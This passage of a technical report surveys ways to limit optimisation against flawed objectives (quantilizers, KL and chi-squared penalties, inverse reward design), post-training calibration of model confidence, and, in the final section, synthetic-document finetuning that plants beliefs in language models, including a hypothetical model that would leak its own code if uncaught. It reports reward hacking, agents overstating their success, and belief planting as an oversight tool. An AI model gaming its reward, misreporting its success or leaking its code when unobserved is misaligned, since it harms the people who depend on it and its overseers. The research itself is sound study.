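Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ D(a)·c(a).

The agent's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The designer only needs to know that the trusted person does little harm on average, not which actions are harmful.

Suppose an agent has to cut a company's cloud-computing bill, and its score is the money it saves. The plans the company's engineers might choose save between $0 and $1,000, with all amounts equally likely. One in 10,000 of these plans saves the full $1,000 by deleting the only backups, and the score does not include the resulting loss. The table shows the average result, savings minus loss, for two sizes of loss.

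| Agent | How often it deletes the backups | Average saving | Net result if the loss is $100,000 | Net result if the loss is $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the engineers (q = 1) | 1 in 10,000 | $500 | $490 | $400 |
| q = 0.5 | 1 in 5,000 | $750 | $730 | $550 |
| q = 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | $950 | $850 | −$50 |
| q = 0.01 | 1 in 100 | $995 | −$5 | −$9,005 |
| Takes the highest score | Always | $1,000 | −$99,000 | −$999,000 |

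A designer who expects the smaller loss might reasonably set q to 0.1. If the company then grows and its data become ten times as valuable, the same agent does worse than the engineers it was supposed to improve on. The bound still limits the agent's average harm to ten times the engineers', but theirs is now larger, and ten times that exceeds the savings. In this example the best q is √(h/500), where h is the engineers' average harm in dollars, so it rises from 0.14 to 0.45 when the stakes rise tenfold.

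A change of setting can also make the base distribution unsafe. Suppose the engineers are used to firms that keep second copies, and 5% of their plans delete old snapshots to save nearly the full $1,000. At a firm without second copies, where each deletion loses $100,000, their plans would cause an average harm of $5,000. An agent with q at 0.1 would delete the snapshots half the time, causing an average harm of $50,000.

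MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor of 1/q can apply at every step. An agent that samples from the best tenth of actions at each of five steps can make a disastrous five-step sequence up to 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to whole sequences of decisions, but assumes that the unknown costs are independent.

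A quantilizer may be less likely to remove its own limit than the self-modifying agents described earlier. An agent that aims only for a good enough score might build a maximiser to get it. A quantilizer will build one at most 1/q times as often as the people whose actions make up its base distribution would, if its limit also applies to that choice.

The bound depends on the direction of the error. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization gives the best guarantee if the score can leave out harms of any size but benefits only up to some limit. If the score can also leave out unlimited benefits, only plain imitation has any guarantee, because the demonstrators' average no longer limits the harm from high-scoring plans. For example, half of their plans might do a hidden million dollars of good and the other half a hidden million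 of harm, and the top tenth by score might all be harmful. If the hidden harm has a known limit, either imitating or maximising has a better guarantee than anything in between.

Carey also tested the method in three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. In a pinball game, for example, a program can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. Quantilizers beat score-maximising agents on the true objective in all three tasks. The quantilizer with q at 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation on a task with a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one to which the guarantee applied. The proof assumes that the agent can sample from the base distribution, whereas Carey's agents had to learn from examples, and the best 1% of the 3,835 hopping demonstrations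 is only about 38.

### The penalty on language models

Developers usually limit the optimisation of a language model in a different way. They train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to write answers that it scores highly. The language model may exploit the reward model's errors, so, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, training typically maximises

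average score − β·KL(new model ‖ reference model).

The reference is often the language model as it stood before this stage. The *KL divergence* measures how far the new model has moved from it. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. Developers subtract the penalty from the reward, but it works as a limit on search because it depends on how far the model has moved, not on whether people like the result.

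*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, states that the best new model assigns each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(score/β). Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer one time in a million, and the reward model overrates that answer by 10 points while scoring all others at 0. With β at 1, the new model gives the harmful answer about 2% of the time. With β at 0.5, it gives the harmful answer almost every time. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 would give it at most once in 100,000 answers, however large the scoring error.

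Another common method generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A comment on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* describes this as simpler than a quantilizer and almost as good. The method has a similar bound, because a harmful answer can be kept only if it is generated, and the chance of generating one in n draws is at most n times the chance in a single draw.

### How far to optimise

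Gao and colleagues measured what happens as optimisation goes further, using language models of the GPT-3 series. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against those, and checked the results with the large one. The true score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain from picking the best of n answers was close to

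d·(a − b·d),

and the gain from reinforcement learning was close to d·(a − b·log d), where a and b depend on the reward model. They chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Under the first formula, failing to loosen a limit after the reward model changes loses a smaller share of the available gain than failing to tighten one. The gain is greatest at d = a/(2b). Suppose a designer sets the limit there, and the reward model then changes in a way that affects only b. If b halves, stopping at the old limit still secures three quarters of the gain now available. If b doubles, the gain at the old limit is zero.

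The limit on optimisation need not change when the language model is replaced. When Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. They also found that the KL penalty acted much like stopping early and did not improve the true score at a given distance, though they warned that this could depend on their training settings. In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reported that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

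Later work suggests that distance from the reference model isn't the only thing that matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) examines a procedure that periodically replaces the reference with the current model during training. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by e^(score/β) again, so k stages should produce the same model as one stage with a penalty of β/k. The flawed score was about the same either way, as expected, but the true score was significantly higher with the replacements.

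The penalty can also fail when a reward model makes occasional enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme ones are not rare enough, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the one it started from. For example, suppose the reference model gives a certain useless answer once in a trillion times, and the reward model overrates that answer by a million points. If the new model gives it once in 1,000 times and otherwise stays the same, its average reward rises by 1,000, but its KL divergence is only about 0.02. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-a-trillion error would be about 7 points. The same change would then raise the average reward by only 0.007, which is less than the penalty of about 0.02 when β is 1.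 Kwa and colleagues measured reward models whose errors appeared to be light-tailed, but warned that those of future reward models might not be.

### Setting the limit from the quality of the objective

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation turns harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on it. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a way to set one for a particular reward. They assume that the flawed reward has a correlation r with the true one in the situations that a trusted base policy meets. Their theorem implies that an agent can avoid doing worse than the base policy if it maximises

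flawed reward − σ·√(1 − r²)·√χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the flawed reward under the base policy. The weight on the last term is 0.8σ if r is 0.6, 0.44σ if r is 0.9, and zero if r is 1. The limit therefore disappears as the objective becomes accurate, provided that somebody measures r again.

The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is the average of how many times likelier each outcome has become, minus one. Unlike the KL divergence, it doesn't use a logarithm, so it grows much more when outcomes that were originally very rare become likelier. In the example of the useless answer, the KL divergence was 0.02, but χ² is about a million.

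Laidlaw and colleagues also changed what the penalty compares. The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies take in the same situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changed the actions but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Their penalty therefore compares how often each policy reaches each combination of situation and action. For a chatbot that answers a single question, the two comparisons are the same. The table gives true rewards, where higher is better.

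| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Flawed reward, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

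The chi-squared penalty achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The flawed reward in the pandemic task leaves out the political cost of restrictions, and no limit on search could make up for that omission. The figures also overstate how well every kind of penalty would work in practice, because they show the best of several strengths, and a designer who cannot measure the true reward could not identify the best one.

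*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) uses a small sample of comparisons to set its limit on optimisation in simulated robots. One robot had learned to open a drawer by copying demonstrations. At each step, a planner generated 256 variations on what the robot would have done, a scorer trained on preferences rated them, and the robot acted on a weighted average. Harder search gave more weight to the top-rated plans. Copying alone earned 898 points and always opened the drawer. Hard search with a perfect scorer earned 1,090, so the search itself did no harm. The next table shows the results for learned scorers.

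| Use of the learned scorer | 300 human comparisons | 500 simulated comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle search | 851 (opened 20 of 20) | 707 (18 of 20) |
| Hard search | 216 (0 of 20) | 504 (11 of 20) |
| Hard search, with a penalty where five scorers disagree | 261 (1 of 10) | 801 (10 of 10) |
| Limit set from 100 comparisons | 852 (50 of 50) | 840 (50 of 50) |

The scorer trained on human comparisons had the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons, 97%, but the worst results under hard search. The person had judged 55 of the 300 pairs too close to call, and the planner needed the order of those pairs. Ordinary accuracy tests missed the problem because they did not use the plans the planner would choose between. The scorer trained on 500 simulated comparisons was 88% accurate on held-out comparisons, but its ratings of the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their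 true value.

For the last row, Bakshi and Bose therefore took 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and counted how often the scorer ranked them correctly. If it was right half the time, as expected by chance, the robot did not search. If it was right more often, they estimated the correlation r from that share and set the limit using Laidlaw and colleagues' factor, √(1 − r²). In 2017, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* listed an open problem: whether a quantilizing agent could adjust its own threshold. This rule does something similar for a planner, but it needs an outside judge.

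A judge who shares the objective's blind spots will set the limit too loosely. The results in the table use the simulator's true score to rank the 100 pairs. When the person who had supplied the scorer's training comparisons ranked them instead, the rule set the limit too loosely and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other author ranked them, it opened in all 10.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

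An agent could instead be cautious only where its objective is doubtful. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) has the agent treat its stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants. In this setting the designer makes the mistakes, whereas work on altered rewards for limited planners assumes a competent designer and a limited agent.

The agent knows the world in which the designer tested the reward, and assumes that the designer probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour there. The evidence therefore supports equally well any other reward that would have led to the same behaviour in the test world. In the main example, an engineer designs a reward for a robot that must reach a target by dirt paths and keep off the grass. The engineer never thinks of lava, and the test map contains none, but the real map is 5% lava.

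Suppose the robot considers three possible values for a square of lava, −10, 0 and +10. All three lead to the same route on a map without lava, so the robot has no reason to prefer one. Their average is 0, and a robot that maximises expected reward will cross three squares of lava to save a few steps. Doubt about the reward changes nothing by itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also change the decision rule, so that the robot plans for the worst reward it considers plausible. Crossing the lava then counts as −30, so the robot goes round.

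In their experiments, robots that took the stated reward literally often drove into the lava, and the cautious ones did so less often. The method also worked when the robot had no category for lava and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. It did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could label lava as the target. In another version, lava produced the same reading as grass on one sensor and the same reading as the target on the other. The stated reward relied on one sensor, but the cautious robot preferred a target on which both agreed.

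The possible rewards the robot considers must also include one close to the true reward, or it won't be cautious about the right things. Carey's agent with the wrong sign in its formula failed for that reason. Even when caution works as intended, it can make the robot miss opportunities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They suggest that it should ask the designer about new things. An answer would end its caution about that kind of terrain and leave the rest in place.

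### Fixed limits and caution about novelty

A quantilizer with a fixed q restrains an agent equally in familiar and unfamiliar situations. Inverse reward design restrains it mainly in unfamiliar ones, so it needs less retuning when the surroundings change. But it does little about errors already present where the designer tested the reward. If the engineer had misjudged how bad it is to walk on grass, the robot would take the behaviour on the test map as good evidence that the reward was right. A fixed limit would at least have reduced the damage.

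Novelty is also an imperfect sign of error. In one of Bakshi and Bose's tasks, opening a window, most of the situations the robot met were outside the scorer's training data, yet hard search raised its result from 295 to between 375 and 392. An agent that avoided unfamiliar situations would have lost that gain. The penalty for scorer disagreement in the drawer table is another way to be cautious about doubtful scores. It worked well with the simulated comparisons, where the five scorers disagreed about the strange positions the search had found. But it failed with the human comparisons, because scorers trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Across the tasks, disagreement understated the spread of the scorers' errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

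Critics of limits can reply that a better objective makes them wasteful. If the cloud agent's score counted lost backups in full, the agent could safely take the best plan and save nearly $1,000. It would save $950 with q still at 0.1, and about $775 with q at 0.45, the better setting for high stakes. *GARDO* makes a related point, that a flawed reward still ranks many pairs of images correctly, and proposes a penalty that adapts instead of applying everywhere. With 2,000 simulated comparisons instead of 500, harder search on the drawer task raised the result from 899 to 948, so a limit tuned to the earlier scorer would have reduced the robot's performance. But on a plate-sliding task, the extra data did not help, and hard search still cut the result from 977 to 319.

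Partly repairing the scorer helped most in Bakshi and Bose's tests. They still used 500 comparisons, but took half of them from the planner's own behaviour, where the scorer had been making its mistakes. Hard search then earned 834 points instead of 504. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised this to 975, more than the robot had earned by copying.

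## Experiments on correcting a model's confidence after training

Engineers can often correct a model's confidence without retraining it. They compare its stated probabilities with its results on examples held back from training, then fit a simple formula that adjusts the probabilities to match the results. This repairs an error in the beliefs that users see. But many systems already have a decision threshold that someone tuned to the uncorrected confidence. That threshold offsets the original error, so correcting the confidence can make the system's decisions worse.

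### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence and find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of answers that are right. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) · |share right − average confidence|

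Here is an invented example with 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| 70–80% | 30 | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.5 × 15 = 13 points. A model can have a low ECE without being useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can score perfectly by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. In the example, 68 of the 100 answers are right, so a model that attached 68% to every answer would have an ECE of zero but would not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

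### Temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) proposed the simplest widely used correction, *temperature scaling*. A classifier gives each possible answer a raw score z, then turns the scores into probabilities by taking e^z for each answer and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number T before this conversion. Engineers choose the T that maximizes the average logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, using held-out examples with known answers. Finding T takes a fraction of a second.

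| Answer | Raw score | Probability, T = 1 | Probability, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| B | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% |
| C | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% |

The model still ranks A above B and B above C, so its accuracy stays the same. Setting T above 1 lowers its confidence in its first choice, and setting T below 1 raises it. With two possible answers, setting T to 2 takes the square root of the odds. The same distortion made up for curved values in Herold and Netzer's agent, but here it corrects odds that were too extreme.

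### Repairing the confidence or moving the threshold

Suppose a program reads invoices and either pays them or passes them to a clerk. Paying a correctly read invoice saves $1 and paying a misread one costs $4, so the program should pay when its chance of being right is at least 80%. But the program is overconfident, and the odds it reports are the square of the true odds. When its true chance of being right is 80% (4 to 1), it reports 94% (16 to 1). The company could correct the confidence by setting T to 2, or leave the confidence alone and offset the error in the decision rule by raising the threshold to 94%.

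The table compares two kinds of invoice. The program reads the first kind correctly 70% of the time, so paying one loses 50 cents on average. It reads the second kind correctly 90% of the time, so paying one gains 50 cents on average.

| Confidence | Threshold | 70% invoice | 90% invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80% | pays | pays |
| Uncorrected | 94% | passes to clerk | pays |
| Corrected | 94% | passes to clerk | passes to clerk |
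| Corrected | 80% | passes to clerk | pays |

The second and fourth rows are both right. The third row shows what happens if one team raises the threshold and another later adds temperature scaling. The program's confidence is now accurate, but it turns away every invoice with a true chance between 80% and 94%. The only visible effect will be a longer queue at the clerk's desk, not a costly mistake.

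Correcting the model's confidence also makes it easier to adjust the threshold when costs change. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) proves that for a perfectly calibrated model, the best threshold can be calculated directly from the costs. If a misread invoice starts to cost $9, the company with corrected confidence moves its threshold to 90%, while the company with uncorrected confidence needs 98.8%, which it can work out only if it knows how the model's confidence relates to its accuracy.

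A decision threshold calculated from the costs of errors can work badly when the model's scores are uncorrected. *A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration* (2026) tested a model that helps engineers decide which failed software tests to take seriously. With uncorrected scores, the decisions had a cost of 765 on later data and 1,225 on a new workload, measured on the study's own scale. The expected calibration error (ECE) was about 34% in both cases. Decisions based on corrected probabilities usually had a lower cost, even when the engineers' estimate of a cost was wrong by a factor of two.

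### Corrections on familiar and altered data

Guo and colleagues found that modern networks were much more overconfident than older, smaller ones. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident in those classifications. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.3%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the ECE of a 152-layer network fell from 5.5% to 1.9%. Temperature scaling did not help on a set of Reuters news articles, where the ECE was already below 1%. A more flexible method, which fits a matrix of numbers, raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5% because it overfitted the small held-out set.

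In those tests, the held-out examples and the test examples came from the same source. Ovadia and colleagues instead altered the test examples. They trained networks on clean pictures from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100) and tested them on pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five levels of severity. They also used 37 million records from the advertising company Criteo, where the task was to predict whether someone would click on an ad, and replaced a growing share of the entries with random ones.

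Temperature scaling kept the image classifiers' ECE low when the distortion was mild, but ECE rose markedly as the distortion grew. The table gives the ECE across all the altered versions of each dataset. ECE was higher than the "upper quartile" figure on a quarter of the versions. The last column is for an *ensemble*, which averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks.

| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
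|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |
| Criteo, median | 9.7% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| Criteo, upper quartile | 13.5% | 14.9% | 14.1% |

An out-of-date correction was better than none on distorted pictures but worse than none on the advertising data, so a designer cannot assume that a correction fitted to old data will do no harm. The ensemble probably did well on pictures because its networks disagree more about unfamiliar ones, which lowers the averaged confidence without any refitting.

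*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) warns that findings from artificial distortions do not always hold for more realistic shifts, so such distortions may be a poor guide to the changes that systems meet in use.

### What later training does to language models

Language models are fairly well calibrated after *pretraining*, when they learn to predict text, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning may both worsen their calibration. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports notably poor calibration in four open models trained on human preferences, including Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B and Mistral-7B. It selected these models partly because they were poorly calibrated, so they do not show how common poor calibration is.

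Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.6 on average whether it claims to be 60% or 99% sure, and gets 0 if it declines to answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that this training damages calibration, and that a reward for calibrated confidence improves it with little or no loss of accuracy. One such reward subtracts the Brier penalty, the squared gap between confidence and outcome. The same model then loses 0.24 on average if it claims to be 60% sure and 0.39 if it claims to be 99% sure.

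The damage can also come from a detail of the training method. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict outcomes that depend partly on chance, such as the results of scientific experiments. A popular method called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, made the models extremely overconfident. GRPO normally divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. Without this step, the models were well calibrated, as they were under two other methods.

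Rewarding calibration during training corrects the model itself, not just the confidence shown to users, but the improvement may not extend to new kinds of question. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports better calibration on unfamiliar datasets, but *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) finds that earlier methods of this type still leave models overconfident on such data and reduce their reasoning ability somewhat. The calibration findings are compatible, since a model can become better calibrated and still be overconfident. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to models initially using a narrow range of confidence levels, so that they seldom try others during training. Teaching them a wider range beforehand improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

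*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that asking reasoning models to examine their own reasoning more critically generally improved their calibration but made Claude more overconfident.

### New tasks and new versions

Researchers who correct a language model's confidence after training generally refit the correction for each task. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) refits it for every combination of model and dataset, and calls recalibration necessary when the domain changes.

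*Baszta* (2026) tested corrections to a Polish safety classifier on texts from a new source. It measured performance by F1, which combines the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are justified, and has a maximum of 1. With corrections fitted to the original data, the classifier scored only about 0.22. When the researchers instead fitted a separate temperature and threshold for each category of harm on 172 of the new texts, it scored 0.70 on the other 348, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.49 to 0.80. *Baszta* credits temperature scaling with transferring where the other methods failed, but the successful version also used labelled examples from the new source, which may explain much of the gain.

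Lenders face a harder version of this problem because they must make a loan before they learn whether the borrower will repay it. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) found that recalibration reduced the ECE on loans from a later period by 64% to 93%. The correction used the outcomes of those later loans, so it could not have guided the decisions to grant them.

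Replacing the model can be as disruptive as changing the task. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) compared six small models that decide when an assistant should interrupt a conversation with a hint. Limiting wrong interruptions to 2% of the moments that needed no hint required a threshold of 0.205 for one model and 0.725 for another. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered a model's F1 by 28 points out of 100. The model that best ranked the moments by need was also the worst calibrated, with an ECE of 30%, against 4% for the best calibrated. An engineer who switched to a model because it ranked moments better, but kept the old threshold, could therefore make the assistant worse.

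Developers also use language models to judge other models' work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared successive versions of three judges, from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Changing the version reversed more verdicts than rerunning the same version did, by 12, 35 and 14 percentage points respectively. Refitting the new Qwen judge's scores on a set of reference items raised its F1 from 0.78 to 0.83. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of items the same score. Refitting could do little for it, because items that have the same score before refitting also have the same score afterward.

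A developer can instead promise users that a score will keep its meaning. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a way to do this for security software at Cisco. Each release gets its own correction, so that a threshold of 0.5 always flags one harmless item in 1,000 and a threshold of 0.7 always flags one in 10,000. Customers can keep their thresholds when the model changes. Fitting the correction requires only harmless examples, which are plentiful and change slowly, but it takes about 64,000 to keep the false-alarm rate at 0.5 within 25% of its target. In a test on credit-card fraud, false-alarm rates were within 2.3% of their targets down to one in 1,000, and within 7.2% at one in 10,000. That test used a single model, so it did not show whether scores keep their meaning when the model is updated.

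### Agents that overrate their own chances

An agent's confidence that it can do a job affects which jobs it takes on. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three coding agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then asked another copy of each agent's model to review each result and estimate the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
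|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the ECE from 42% to 30% for GPT and from 37% to 24% for Claude. For GPT, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad work by about the same amount. A correction called *Platt scaling*, which can shift the log odds as well as rescale them, reduced the ECE to 1%.

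Yet the corrected estimates were hardly more useful for choosing between pieces of work. Given a random pair of one successful and one failed task, GPT's reviewer would rate the successful one higher only 58% of the time, and Platt scaling does not change the order. Most corrected estimates must therefore lie near the average of 35%. A manager who accepted only work rated above 50% would accept most of it before the correction and very little afterward.

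Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, studied how such estimates affect decisions. They offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model would succeed half the time. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that correctly predicted which tasks it could complete, and accepted only those, would average 50 cents per contract offered.

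Every model remained overconfident, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them by the fifth contract, which was the right proportion, and its profits rose. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were close to what expected utility theory recommends for an agent with their inflated estimates and an aversion to risk. Sonnet 3.5's cautious values therefore seem to have offset its overconfident beliefs, but only partly, because it became no better at telling which contracts it could complete.

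If this account is right, correcting only the model's confidence could reduce its profits. Like the optimistic but timid manager described earlier, the model might then turn down work worth taking. Barkan and colleagues did not test this.

The evidence also fits other explanations. The researchers inferred the aversion to risk by comparing the models' choices with their stated estimates. A model that acted on accurate private estimates but stated inflated ones would produce the same results, and correcting its stated numbers would do no harm. The instructions may also have contributed, since they told the models to decline any contract they were not confident about and to treat a past failure as a sign of overconfidence.

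### Why one number is not enough

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, half about arithmetic and half about law, and always reports 90% confidence. It is right on 95% of the arithmetic questions and 65% of the law questions, or 80% overall. The best single temperature, about 1.59, lowers its reported confidence to 80% on every question. The ECE is then zero, but the model's confidence is 15 points too low on arithmetic and 15 points too high on law. If nine in ten later questions concern law, the model will be right only 68% of the time while still reporting 80% confidence.

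The size of an error can vary with the stage of the work as well as the subject. Kaddour and colleagues had a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 watch tasks in progress. Its average estimate of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, when the true rate was 27%. A correction fitted early on would therefore lower later estimates that were already too low. By contrast, Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models judging their own work grew more overconfident as they went along.

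A single temperature also cannot change which answer a model prefers. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) further trained models to produce outputs that follow a given probability distribution. For ten of the twelve models, this training worked better than even the best temperature for each prompt, chosen in hindsight.

### Corrections that adapt

The obvious remedy is to fit a separate correction for each group of inputs. In the example, a temperature of about 0.75 for arithmetic and 3.5 for law would make the model's confidence accurate on both, even if the mix of questions changed. This works only if the system can tell the groups apart, has enough labelled examples of each, and performs as well within each group as before. Dividing the inputs more finely leaves fewer examples per group.

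*Conformal prediction* returns a set of answers that should include the right one, say, 90% of the time, without changing the model's probabilities. The designer takes 99 held-out questions, ranks the probabilities the model gave to the right answers from highest to lowest, and uses the 90th as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.2, the system responds to a new question with every answer that has a probability of at least 0.2. The guarantee holds however poor the model's confidence is, but a poor model produces large sets.

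In this report's terms, the cut-off is an offset in the decision rule, and it can produce errors like the invoice threshold. With a cut-off of 0.2, the system would return only answer A from the earlier table of raw scores. If someone then set T to 2, the system would return both A and B. Recomputing the cut-off after changing T solves this problem.

The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the held-out ones, and it covers only the average. If half the questions are about arithmetic and half about law, a system could include the right answer 99% of the time for arithmetic and 81% for law and still meet a target of 90%. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to cases where the mix of inputs changes, by giving more weight to held-out examples of the kinds that have become more common. If law rises from half of the questions to nine in ten, each law example gets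 a weight of 1.8 and each arithmetic example 0.2. The designer must know or estimate these weights, and the right answers to each kind of question must not have changed, as they might if parliament rewrote the law.

Designers can also choose a new threshold when conditions change. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested this on news headlines from successive years, among other data. When the change between years was large and abrupt, choosing a new threshold worked best. When the change was mild, a procedure that also kept training the model used fewer resources. That procedure could fail when it chose its threshold on examples the model had just learned from, or on a sample that did not represent the new data. Using separate examples did not fully solve the problem, possibly because too few remained to justify any new threshold, so the system kept the old one.

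In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version of conformal prediction that adjusts after every answer. With a target miss rate of 10%, it might lower the miss rate it allows by 0.9 percentage points after each miss, which makes the answer sets larger, and raise it by 0.1 points after each success. These adjustments balance when one set in ten misses, so the actual miss rate approaches the target over time however the data change. The rate may still be far from the target during a sudden change or for one group of questions. The method also needs prompt feedback on whether each answer was right. If nobody notices an agent's mistakes, the method will count them as successes and make the sets smaller.

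## Language-model experiments that alter beliefs or instructions to steer values

Besides recalibrating how sure a language model claims to be, researchers have changed what it believes, or what its developers tell it during training, to try to make it behave better. The suspected flaw is usually in the model's values or in the reward that shapes them, so these experiments are closer to the main worry in AI safety than most of the work on altered rewards.

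### Planting a belief

Suppose a developer suspects that a model would leak its own code if it could do so without getting caught. The developer could repair the problem by training the model not to want to leak, or offset it by convincing the model that somebody watches for leaks. If the model values a successful leak at 10 and getting caught at −30, it will hold back when it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 25%.

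In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) mention this as one possible use of the technique, which they studied at Anthropic. They add that the model need not be convinced, because making it more uncertain about its situation may be enough.

The technique starts with a detailed description of a world in which the chosen claim is true. A language model lists the kinds of documents that might mention the claim in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then writes and revises examples of them. The developers train the target model on about 40,000 of these documents as if they were ordinary text from the web.

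Wang and colleagues planted false claims in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1. They tested belief with multiple-choice and open questions. In the hardest test, the model read descriptions of the true and false versions and judged which was more likely. The models accepted most claims but not the most absurd ones. Some answers also depended on how the belief was tested. A Claude model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used that false law in a physics problem, but chose the correct inverse-square law when shown both.

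In one of their two demonstrations, they taught models false information about hazardous topics, and the models gave it even to users who had bypassed the models' safeguards. In the other, they planted a belief that led misaligned models to take a specific action that revealed their misalignment. Neither demonstration aimed to deter a misaligned model.

### How firmly models hold planted beliefs

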